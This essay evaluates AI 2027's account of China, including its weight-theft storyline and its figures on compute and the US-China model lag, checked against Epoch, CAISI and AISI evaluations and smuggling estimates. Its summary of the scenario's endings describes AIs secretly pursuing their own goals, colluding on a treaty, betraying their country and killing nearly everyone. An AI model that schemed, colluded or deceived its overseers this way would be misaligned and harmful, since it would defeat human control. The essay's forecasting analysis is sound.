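# Judging AI 2027's account of China and the theft of American model weights

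## What AI 2027 says about China

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a forecast in the form of a story that follows the United States and China month by month as they race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best humans at every mental task. Five people wrote it. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who, in a shorter scenario in 2021, correctly predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports, among other things. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their draft to make it readable. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and took comments from more than 100 people.

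AI 2027 supports its main text with longer supplements on compute, security, timelines, takeoff (the speed of progress once AI does AI research) and the goals that AI systems might acquire. Two of them matter most for its account of China. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects how many AI chips the world will have through the end of 2027 and how they will be divided among companies and countries. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how well each side can guard its models and when a theft might succeed.

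### The terms

AI 2027 uses two fictional companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. DeepCent is the leading Chinese company and stands in for firms such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba. OpenBrain's successive models are named Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on, and China steals Agent-2.

China steals the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are stored in one very large file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model and continue training it. Weights differ from algorithmic secrets, which are know-how about training methods that a researcher can remember. Dean compares a kilobyte of such know-how a month with about two terabytes of weights, which is why Chinese spies in the story collect secrets for years before anyone tries to steal the file.

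Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI. AI 2027 measures it in H100-equivalents, one of which is the power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard in 2024. Dean excludes chips that fall well short of the H100 (his rule of thumb for the cutoff is a quarter of its efficiency), so his total leaves out many older and weaker chips, in China and elsewhere. American and allied export controls limit what advanced chips and chipmaking machines China can buy. Dean forecasts that these controls will only partly hold China back, because he expects poor enforcement and a good deal of smuggling.

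The lag is the time by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one, and its length depends a good deal on which models are compared. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, and the two were roughly equal. AI 2027 argues in its notes that the real gap was longer than a month, because OpenAI probably had a model as good as R1 for some months before it released o1. The scenario therefore measures the lag against OpenBrain's internal models, which outsiders cannot see.

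The last quantity is the research speed multiplier, which AI 2027 calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI help improves its algorithms as much in one week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. The multiplier covers only algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growing compute, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast.

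### From mid-2026 to August 2027

AI 2027's China storyline begins in mid-2026, under the heading "China Wakes Up". Export controls and a lack of state support have left the country short of chips. It holds about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its own chips are about three years behind those that Taiwan makes for American designers. According to the notes, China has 3 million H100-equivalents, twice what it had a year before. The increase comes from smuggled Nvidia systems (450,000), Huawei's 910C chips (800,000) and weaker chips that China imports legally (250,000). DeepCent does impressive work with what it has and is about six months behind OpenBrain, which would rank it in the middle among OpenBrain's American rivals.

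In AI 2027, the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party had always preferred factories to software companies, which he distrusted. Hawks in the party then persuade him that he can no longer ignore the AI race, so he commits the country to it and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies must immediately share their findings, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent. At first the companies share only ideas, but by the end of 2026 they are also sharing weights and dividing jobs among each other's data centres.

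The state also founds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and guarded housing for the researchers. Nearly half of China's AI compute now works for the collective, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. AI 2027 explains that the shares are not higher because many existing chips run recommendation systems and other ordinary services, others are scattered across small sites, and some firms had already ordered chips for their own purposes. The zone has enough electricity for the largest single cluster in the world, but it will not have enough chips for at least a year.

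None of this closes the gap, because better models now speed up research and OpenBrain has the better models. Chinese intelligence therefore plans to steal one. The planners expect to get only one chance, since OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. They could steal Agent-1 now, but they decide to wait for a stronger model, at the risk that OpenBrain's security will be too tight by then.

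Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. OpenBrain keeps the model secret from the public, but the Chinese government has spies among the 250 or so researchers and officials who know what it can do. Many of the spies act under pressure, for example because they have family in China.

In AI 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain has shown the model to the American government, and officials have added security requirements to its defence contract, but too late. The Chinese leadership orders the theft, and the attackers use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in under two hours. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, and the White House soon knows that a state was behind it. The President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China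 has cut the zone off from outside networks and divided it internally into sealed compartments. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan, while DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running.

In AI 2027, China still trails after stealing the weights because its chips are weaker and of mixed types that work badly together, so training runs are slower and fail more often. The stolen Agent-2 helps DeepCent's engineers fix much of this within about a month, but China is still short of chips. OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres, which would make a second theft of the same kind far slower. Beijing is left with one spy, who passes on algorithmic secrets until American wiretaps catch him in August.

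By August 2027 DeepCent has trained the stolen model further and is two months behind OpenBrain. China has 10% of the world's compute, while American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. DeepCent progresses at about half OpenBrain's pace, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to compute. A new round of export controls makes the gap more likely to grow than to shrink. In Beijing the doves want to try another theft, perhaps by getting people physically into a data centre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC still produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. Chinese diplomats also sound out the Americans about an arms control treaty, without success. In Washington the Pentagon draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centres with military force.

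The table sets out the numbers for these months and, for reference, for the two endings.

| Date in the story | China's compute | DeepCent's lag | The zone at Tianwan | Research speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 12% of the world's | Six months | Founded; receives over 80% of new chips | OpenBrain 1.5 (early 2026) |
| February 2027 | DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's | Steals Agent-2 | 40% of China's compute: 2 million H100-equivalents, 2 gigawatts | OpenBrain 3 (January) |
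| August 2027 | 10% of the world's | Two months | 60% of China's compute: 5 million H100-equivalents, 4 gigawatts | DeepCent 10, OpenBrain 25 |
| November 2027, race ending | – | Three months | – | – |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | One-fifth of OpenBrain's | Roughly level | DeepCent works entirely inside it | – |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | – | Close behind | – | DeepCent 150, OpenBrain 200 |

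The August figures are consistent. OpenBrain reached a multiplier of 10 in June, so DeepCent, with a multiplier of 10 in August, is two months behind. At the speeds OpenBrain reaches that summer, two months covers roughly two to four years of ordinary progress in algorithms. The six-month lag in 2026, at a multiplier of 1.5, came to about nine months of such progress. The theft therefore cuts China's lag by two-thirds in calendar time, but China is further behind than before in the amount of research DeepCent would have to do to catch up.

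Dean expects China's share of the world's compute to stay at 12 or 13% through 2027, but the main story has 10%. The most likely explanation is that the 10% covers only the chips that DeepCent uses, which are about three-quarters of the national total according to the notes. Testing the 10% figure requires deciding whether it covers DeepCent or all of China, and whether to count the chips that Chinese firms own or those they use. Dean estimates that China's four largest technology companies own 8 or 9%. He gets to 12 or 13% by adding about half of the compute in the rest of the world, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, because he thinks Chinese users rent it or smuggle it home.

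### Two endings

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027. A whistleblower tells the press that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, seems to be working against its makers, and a committee of company and government people has to choose between shutting it down and carrying on. The case for carrying on rests partly on China, which the short summary of AI 2027 describes at this point as "only a few months behind". The committee votes 6 to 4 in both endings, for carrying on in one and against it in the other.

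In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 secretly builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own ends. DeepCent falls to three months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary fears that American AI could bring down his government, and his safety researchers have made him afraid that AI could escape control. He offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. Both countries let their AIs run a vast military build-up through 2028. In 2029 they sign a peace deal that replaces both national AIs with one jointly designed system. The two AIs have arranged the deal for their own benefit, and neither cares about the country that built it. In 2030 the joint system kills nearly everyone.

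The slowdown ending of AI 2027 goes better for people and much worse for the Chinese Communist Party. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and uses its lead to build a safer model. By December 2027 the two sides are about level, though the President has used emergency powers to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' compute, leaving it with five times as much as DeepCent. Beijing wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one; AI 2027 adds that it was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. The talks produce nothing, and OpenBrain's compute slowly restores its lead. DeepCent, with fewer people who understand AI control and no time to spare, picks a safety method that does not work. In July 2028 its model, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China to the American AI in return for a share of the resources in space. The public treaty that follows averts war. Around 2030 protests for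 democracy break out in China, the party's own AI systems sabotage the crackdown, and a bloodless coup ends its rule.

China does not win in either ending of AI 2027. In both, it asks for a deal, and its leadership ends up with an AI it does not control. China's position at each stage depends mostly on how much compute it has.

### What kind of forecast it is

AI 2027 describes itself as an attempt at "predictive accuracy" and says it recommends nothing. It lays out one specific path among many so that others can say where they disagree and check later who was right. A sequence of specific events is less likely than any one of them, so someone who thinks the full story improbable may still think a theft of American weights quite likely. The claims about China therefore have to be judged separately.

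AI 2027's claims about China rest on different kinds of support. AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because up to then it mostly extends straight trend lines in compute, algorithms and test scores. It says that events in 2027 could run up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. China's 12% share of compute, its three-year lag in chips and its six-month lag in models belong to the earlier period, while the theft of the weights, the forces around Taiwan and both endings belong to the later one. The General Secretary's commitment to an AI push and the founding of the Centralized Development Zone are dated 2026, but they are guesses about a political decision rather than extensions of a trend, and a reader should probably trust them less than the chip counts for the same period. Dean makes a similar distinction in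 his compute supplement, where he calls his figures for production and distribution informed forecasts and his account of how a leading company would use its chips a best guess.

When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was its forecast for the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). Its median forecasts, the dates by which AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. For the story's first big milestone, an AI that can do all the coding work of a top AI company's best engineer, the medians ranged from 2028 to 2030, while the story puts it in March 2027. Slower progress would also delay the theft, because Beijing times it by what the American model can do.

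In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to AI 2027 to stop people reading it as a flat prediction of AGI in 2027, and pointed to newer forecasts. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the project published in early 2026, drops the assumption of one dominant American company and puts two American competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. Neither change revises China's share of compute, its lag or the theft.

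Some readers think that AI 2027 underrates China. They doubt that a gap of several months would last, or that a shortage of foreign chips would keep the country in second place for long. AI 2027's main answer is that compute decides the race. Other readers think that the story invents a Chinese state whose leader comes to believe in AGI, merges rival companies within a year and concentrates the national effort in a single guarded zone. If they are right, China has no motive to build the zone or steal Agent-2, and much of the fear that drives the American committee's vote has no basis.

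## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

AI 2027 puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. Estimates for real models in 2026 run from a couple of weeks to eight months. Much of that spread comes from how people measure, so anyone checking the number should know the steps:

1. Choose the pair. Decide whether to compare models that companies have released or models they use only in-house, and whether to count every Chinese model or only open-weight ones, which anyone can download.
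2. Choose a measure, either a single test or an index that combines many.
3. Find the date when the American frontier (the best American model of the day) stood at the Chinese model's score.
4. Count the months from that date to the day of the comparison.

### Epoch's index and a worked example

The most convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale. No single benchmark works for long, because Epoch AI estimates that the best models tend to get nearly everything right on one within one to three years. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier estimate, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, was about 15.

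Dividing the gap in points by the yearly rise and multiplying by twelve gives the gap in months. At 14 points a year, a five-point gap is 5 ÷ 14 × 12, or about 4.3 months. At 15 points a year, it is four months.

For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6, compared with 157.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the best American model that day. The difference of 6.1 points is equivalent to about five months. Release dates show a similar gap. GPT-5 scored below Kimi K2.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored above it, at 153.5, and came out on 18 November 2025, five months and two days before Kimi K2.6.

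Small changes in method change this result considerably. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. The gap in points jumped to 7.8, or about six and a half months at the trend rate, though the date on which the frontier passed Kimi's level had not moved. A lag measured by dates instead grows by a day each day until a stronger Chinese model appears. The starting date matters too. Counting from GPT-5's release, as in the claim that Kimi K2.6 "is a bit better than GPT-5, which came out in August", gives more than eight months from the same scores, because GPT-5 stayed near the top for a while after its release. Many public claims about the lag have this form, and they give longer lags than Epoch's for that reason alone. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is almost level with GPT-5.5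 Pro.

Epoch AI measured the gap for each day from 2023 to December 2025. It took the best Chinese model up to that day and calculated how long ago the leading American model last had the same score, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, released in March 2023. By the end of the data, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026.

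Epoch's newer figure puts the lag of open-weight models at four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, but it uses a more lenient rule. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older frontier model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch instead requires the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, which is between six and seven months of progress at the trend of 14 or 15 points a year. The six-month figure fits that trend better, so it is the better one to compare with AI 2027.

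Open-weight models represent China fairly well, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But an open-weight comparison leaves out Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which came out at the end of March 2026, was available only through a paid service, and scored higher than the open Kimi K2.5.

### What the government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, downloads Chinese models, runs them on its own servers and gives them the same budget as American models. It fits an ability θ to each model and a difficulty δ to each benchmark task so that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty. CAISI then rescales ability so that each 400-point increase multiplies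 the odds of solving a task by ten.

In May 2026 CAISI published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested at that point. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as good, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5 and eight months behind the frontier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models that were only two months old.

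The two accounts differ mostly because they use different tests. CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing any results, and it limited developers' access to two of them as far as it could. One of those two, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek scored 44% on it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. But DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three public mathematics tests.

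The same pattern appeared with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai, another Beijing company, released in June 2026. Z.ai rated it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 did better on hacking skills, which CAISI scores separately, and matched Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

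CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, so a second tester is useful. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, measures hacking ability only. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at four to seven months. For open-weight models from January to September 2025 AISI had measured six to ten. It used two kinds of test:

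- Seventy short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 here too, which agrees with CAISI. DeepSeek matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older than itself.
- Simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. One needs 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months before it and was behind the hacking frontier even then, so DeepSeek's lag on this test is longer than the headline range.

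AISI gives less weight to the networks because it has fewer of them, and because a model can stall on one through poor planning as well as weak hacking skills. It also thinks its setup slightly understates what open-weight models can do. It warns that open-weight models catching up with the American models of February 2026 does not show that they will match the much larger jumps of April, when GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

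Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together within a week, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but stayed far below the best American models. On the 32-step network it reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32%. It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

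Kimi K3 came much closer to the American models on other tests. On an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, it ranked ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

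Kimi K3 came out 12 weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so comparing their scores shows whether Kimi K3 trails American models by more or less than 12 weeks. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scores higher than GPT-5.5, so the lag is under 12 weeks. On ExploitBench, it scores lower than GPT-5.5 (which CAISI had scored at 41%), so the lag is at least 12 weeks and probably more. Scores from separate runs of ExploitBench differ by a few points (GLM-5.2 got 21% in one report and 24% in another), but not by enough to reverse that order.

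| Chinese model | Measure | American comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Epoch's index | Gemini 3 Pro passed its score in November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, nine benchmarks | Level with GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Level with Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | Level with GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
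| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI and AISI, hacking tasks | Level with Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, simulated networks | Level with Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Above GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Under 12 weeks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ExploitBench | Below GPT-5.5, April 2026 | At least 12 weeks |

### What makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is

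Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, because open-weight models' scores tend to drop further on private tests. The blogger gleech compared models' scores on one test with their scores on a fresh edition that was no harder for people. Western models lost 10% of their score and Chinese models lost 21%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eleven (p = 0.09), so the result is suggestive at best. It hardly changed when he kept only the top models.

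The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If that were right for Epoch's index, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months, about what CAISI found for DeepSeek. The post also says its estimate may be too high. People who run private tests on Chinese models often rent them from outside hosting firms to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers the score. This is less of a concern for CAISI's numbers, since CAISI runs the models itself and checks its setup by reproducing some of the developer's published scores.

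Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may have a similar effect. A model trained to imitate a stronger one can look good on the kinds of question it has seen answered and do worse on long or unfamiliar work. In June 2026 researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unconfirmed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. Tests by Graphistry and another firm, Semgrep, had put GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, so results depend on the choice of test even within security work.

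A test that is too easy hides the lag. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the model scored 98% on one set of school mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 95%, though Mythos Preview is far stronger on nearly everything else. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Averaging easy tests into an index makes the gap between the two countries look smaller, so someone who wants to measure the lag should look first at tests where the best model still fails often. Kimi K3's standing varies widely by test. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it was the first Chinese model to take first place in a ranking of web-page design by human preference. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it got about 39% while some American models came close to 90%. Developers also choose which results to publish.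 *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, of which Kimi K3 beats Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12.

The last distortion comes from measuring the lag in months, because American models now improve more in a month than they used to. Epoch dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, which implies that the index rose about 8 points a year before then. An 8-point gap would have been a year's lag at that speed, and it is between six and seven months now. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in capability stays the same, which may explain some of the narrowing that AISI found in 2026.

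### Released and internal models

All these measurements compare models that companies have released or at least shown to testers, while AI 2027's six-month lag is behind internal models. Dean puts the lag at six months until the theft in early 2027, and he expects internal models to score higher than public ones. Epoch scores only models with enough public results, and it notes that leading closed labs sometimes withhold their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons. For example, Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with no index score.

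One can still reason from the lag between released models to the lag between internal ones. Each country's companies use a model in-house for some time before releasing it. Then

internal lag = released lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time.

The internal lag is the same as the released lag if both sides hold models back equally long, and longer if American companies wait longer. They probably do, because a Chinese company that competes by publishing its weights gains little by holding them back, though nobody outside the companies has good figures. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a rough idea of the American delay in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He finds it plausible that an American lab could have a model like Agent-2 in-house in January 2027, and he expects models of that level on the market in May, four months later. He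 doubts that companies could wait much longer, since they need releases to attract investors and staff. If the released lag is six months, and American companies hold models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the internal lag would be nine months. If American companies waited only two months, it would be seven.

### How well "six months" holds up

Harms, writing for himself and not for MIRI, is the only person here who explicitly disputes AI 2027's picture of China. He agrees with much of the scenario but expects China to be "more impressive/scary" than it suggests. He is not convinced that Chinese researchers are falling further behind, or that they feel they are. He expects know-how to keep spreading between labs through staff who change jobs, published results and espionage, which would stop any front-runner from pulling away. If Beijing centralises its AI work, he thinks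 about six months of centralisation could make China comparable to the American labs, or put it ahead, by August 2027. China would do this through better algorithms, despite its shortage of chips.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about Kimi K3 rather than AI 2027, argues that the gap is wider than the headlines suggest. In *On Kimi K3*, he estimates that the model is at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six. He thinks it is closer in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model works and answers, and further behind in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns mostly from text. He also calls it somewhat distilled and expects it to do better on benchmarks than in practical use. Its published scores come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than Fable or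 Sol in similar tests. He adds that the lag is shorter than it was, but that more now happens in each month.

The evidence fits Mowshowitz's view better than Fedasiuk's. The results that put Kimi K3 within weeks of the frontier rest heavily on public benchmarks, which developers have the means and motive to tune for. CAISI's private tests, ExploitBench and the hardest mathematics all show a longer lag. AI 2027's six-month gap is close to right for released models in mid-2026. It matches CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2 and the stricter version of Epoch's figure, and it is in the middle of the government results, which range from four to eight months.

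AI 2027 puts China six months behind American companies' internal models, which is probably a little short. Seven to nine months seems more likely if American companies wait longer to release their models than Chinese companies do, but those delays are uncertain enough that six could still be right. An error of that size does not harm the scenario much, because a China eight months behind has, if anything, a stronger reason to want Agent-2.

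Harms has a better case on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AI 2027 expects OpenBrain's lead to compound as its models speed up its own research. So far the lag in hacking ability has shrunk, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, with no known theft of weights. Epoch's figure for open-weight models went the other way, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026, so the trend is weak. Even the hacking figures, which favour Harms more, leave China short of what Harms describes. If that lag kept narrowing by two or three months a year, it would be about three months in August 2027, close to the two months that AI 2027 reaches only by having China steal a model. This projection uses two data points from one field, and it assumes that Chinese developers can match the American jumps of April 2026 as quickly as they matched earlier models.

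## Counting China's share of the world's AI compute

AI 2027 attributes China's lag mainly to a shortage of chips, so its account depends on how many chips China really has. The story gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Every published share is a sum of estimates, some of them little better than guesses, because there are no public records of smuggled chips or of how much American cloud compute Chinese firms use. Reporting for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none of them would answer.

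### Channel by channel

Zakaria adds up the compute that Chinese companies get in four ways. He converts each chip to H100-equivalents based on how many 8-bit operations it can do per second. His figures run to roughly the end of 2025.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Largest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia H20s, 224,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | Nvidia chips from 2024 and 2025 |
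| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Huawei, 700,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Data centres in Southeast Asia |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales to China in their filings. Each time Washington tightened its rules, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market. The H20, which it sold from 2024 until April 2025, counts as 15% of an H100, so the 1.5 million that China bought equal 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has very fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model for users. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many users China can serve.

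For Huawei's chips the error goes the other way. On paper, an Ascend 910C, its main AI chip, is worth about 77% of an H100. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by DeepSeek that put it at 60%. At that rate, the 650,000 chips in Zakaria's count are worth 390,000 H100-equivalents instead of 499,000.

Chips that Huawei gets from abroad through proxies are easy to count twice. American rules bar the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies (the processor part of the chip) for shell companies linked to Huawei. The Huawei chips Zakaria counts would need about 1.9 million dies, since each 910C combines two. TSMC could therefore have made the dies for most of the chips the table calls Chinese-designed, and adding a separate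 line for proxies would count many of those chips twice.

Two cross-checks support the total. In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino estimated the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. He and Zakaria compared notes only after both had finished, though Corvino says that his method involves more guessing and that they may both be wrong. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. An H100 does about one petaflop at 16-bit precision. If the official figure uses that precision, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.8 million from Zakaria's three physical channels.

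### How to estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examines smuggling from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it lists the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing in 2024 and 2025, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of them. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the second, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inspection of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000.

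Epoch then discounts the allegations, since courts have not tested most of them and some chips may never have reached China, and scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. Epoch assumes that reporters and police find about a quarter of the trade, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The export-side estimate has a median of 530,000.

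On the Chinese side, the researchers multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one moves in a year. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers moving about 200 to 12,000 chips each, and added an estimate for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method's median is 700,000. Combining the two methods gives 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

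Other estimates are close but not independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk built on that number, and Epoch took its assumptions about sellers from the same work. Estimates also change quickly with the news. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

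AI 2027 has China smuggling in 450,000 H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000, so this figure is one of the scenario's better guesses. The scenario's figure of 800,000 for a year of Huawei's 910C production looks much too high, since Zakaria puts the total for all the 910Cs Huawei had ever delivered at only 499,000.

### Compute that China rents

Chinese companies can use chips they do not own. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that belongs to the American company Oracle. The cluster counts as American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user.

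Chinese companies commonly rent AI chips abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, roughly 37,500 H100-equivalents. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. In May 2026, Carnegie described these rentals as neither secret nor illegal.

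In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King (2026) estimates upper and lower limits on the compute that Chinese customers rent. King starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that rent nothing out leaves 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American labs use leaves 11 million. Correcting for buyers whom Nvidia does not identify leaves about 9 million, the most that Chinese customers could be renting. The deals that journalists have confirmed add up to 670,000, and King thinks the true number is probably near that figure.

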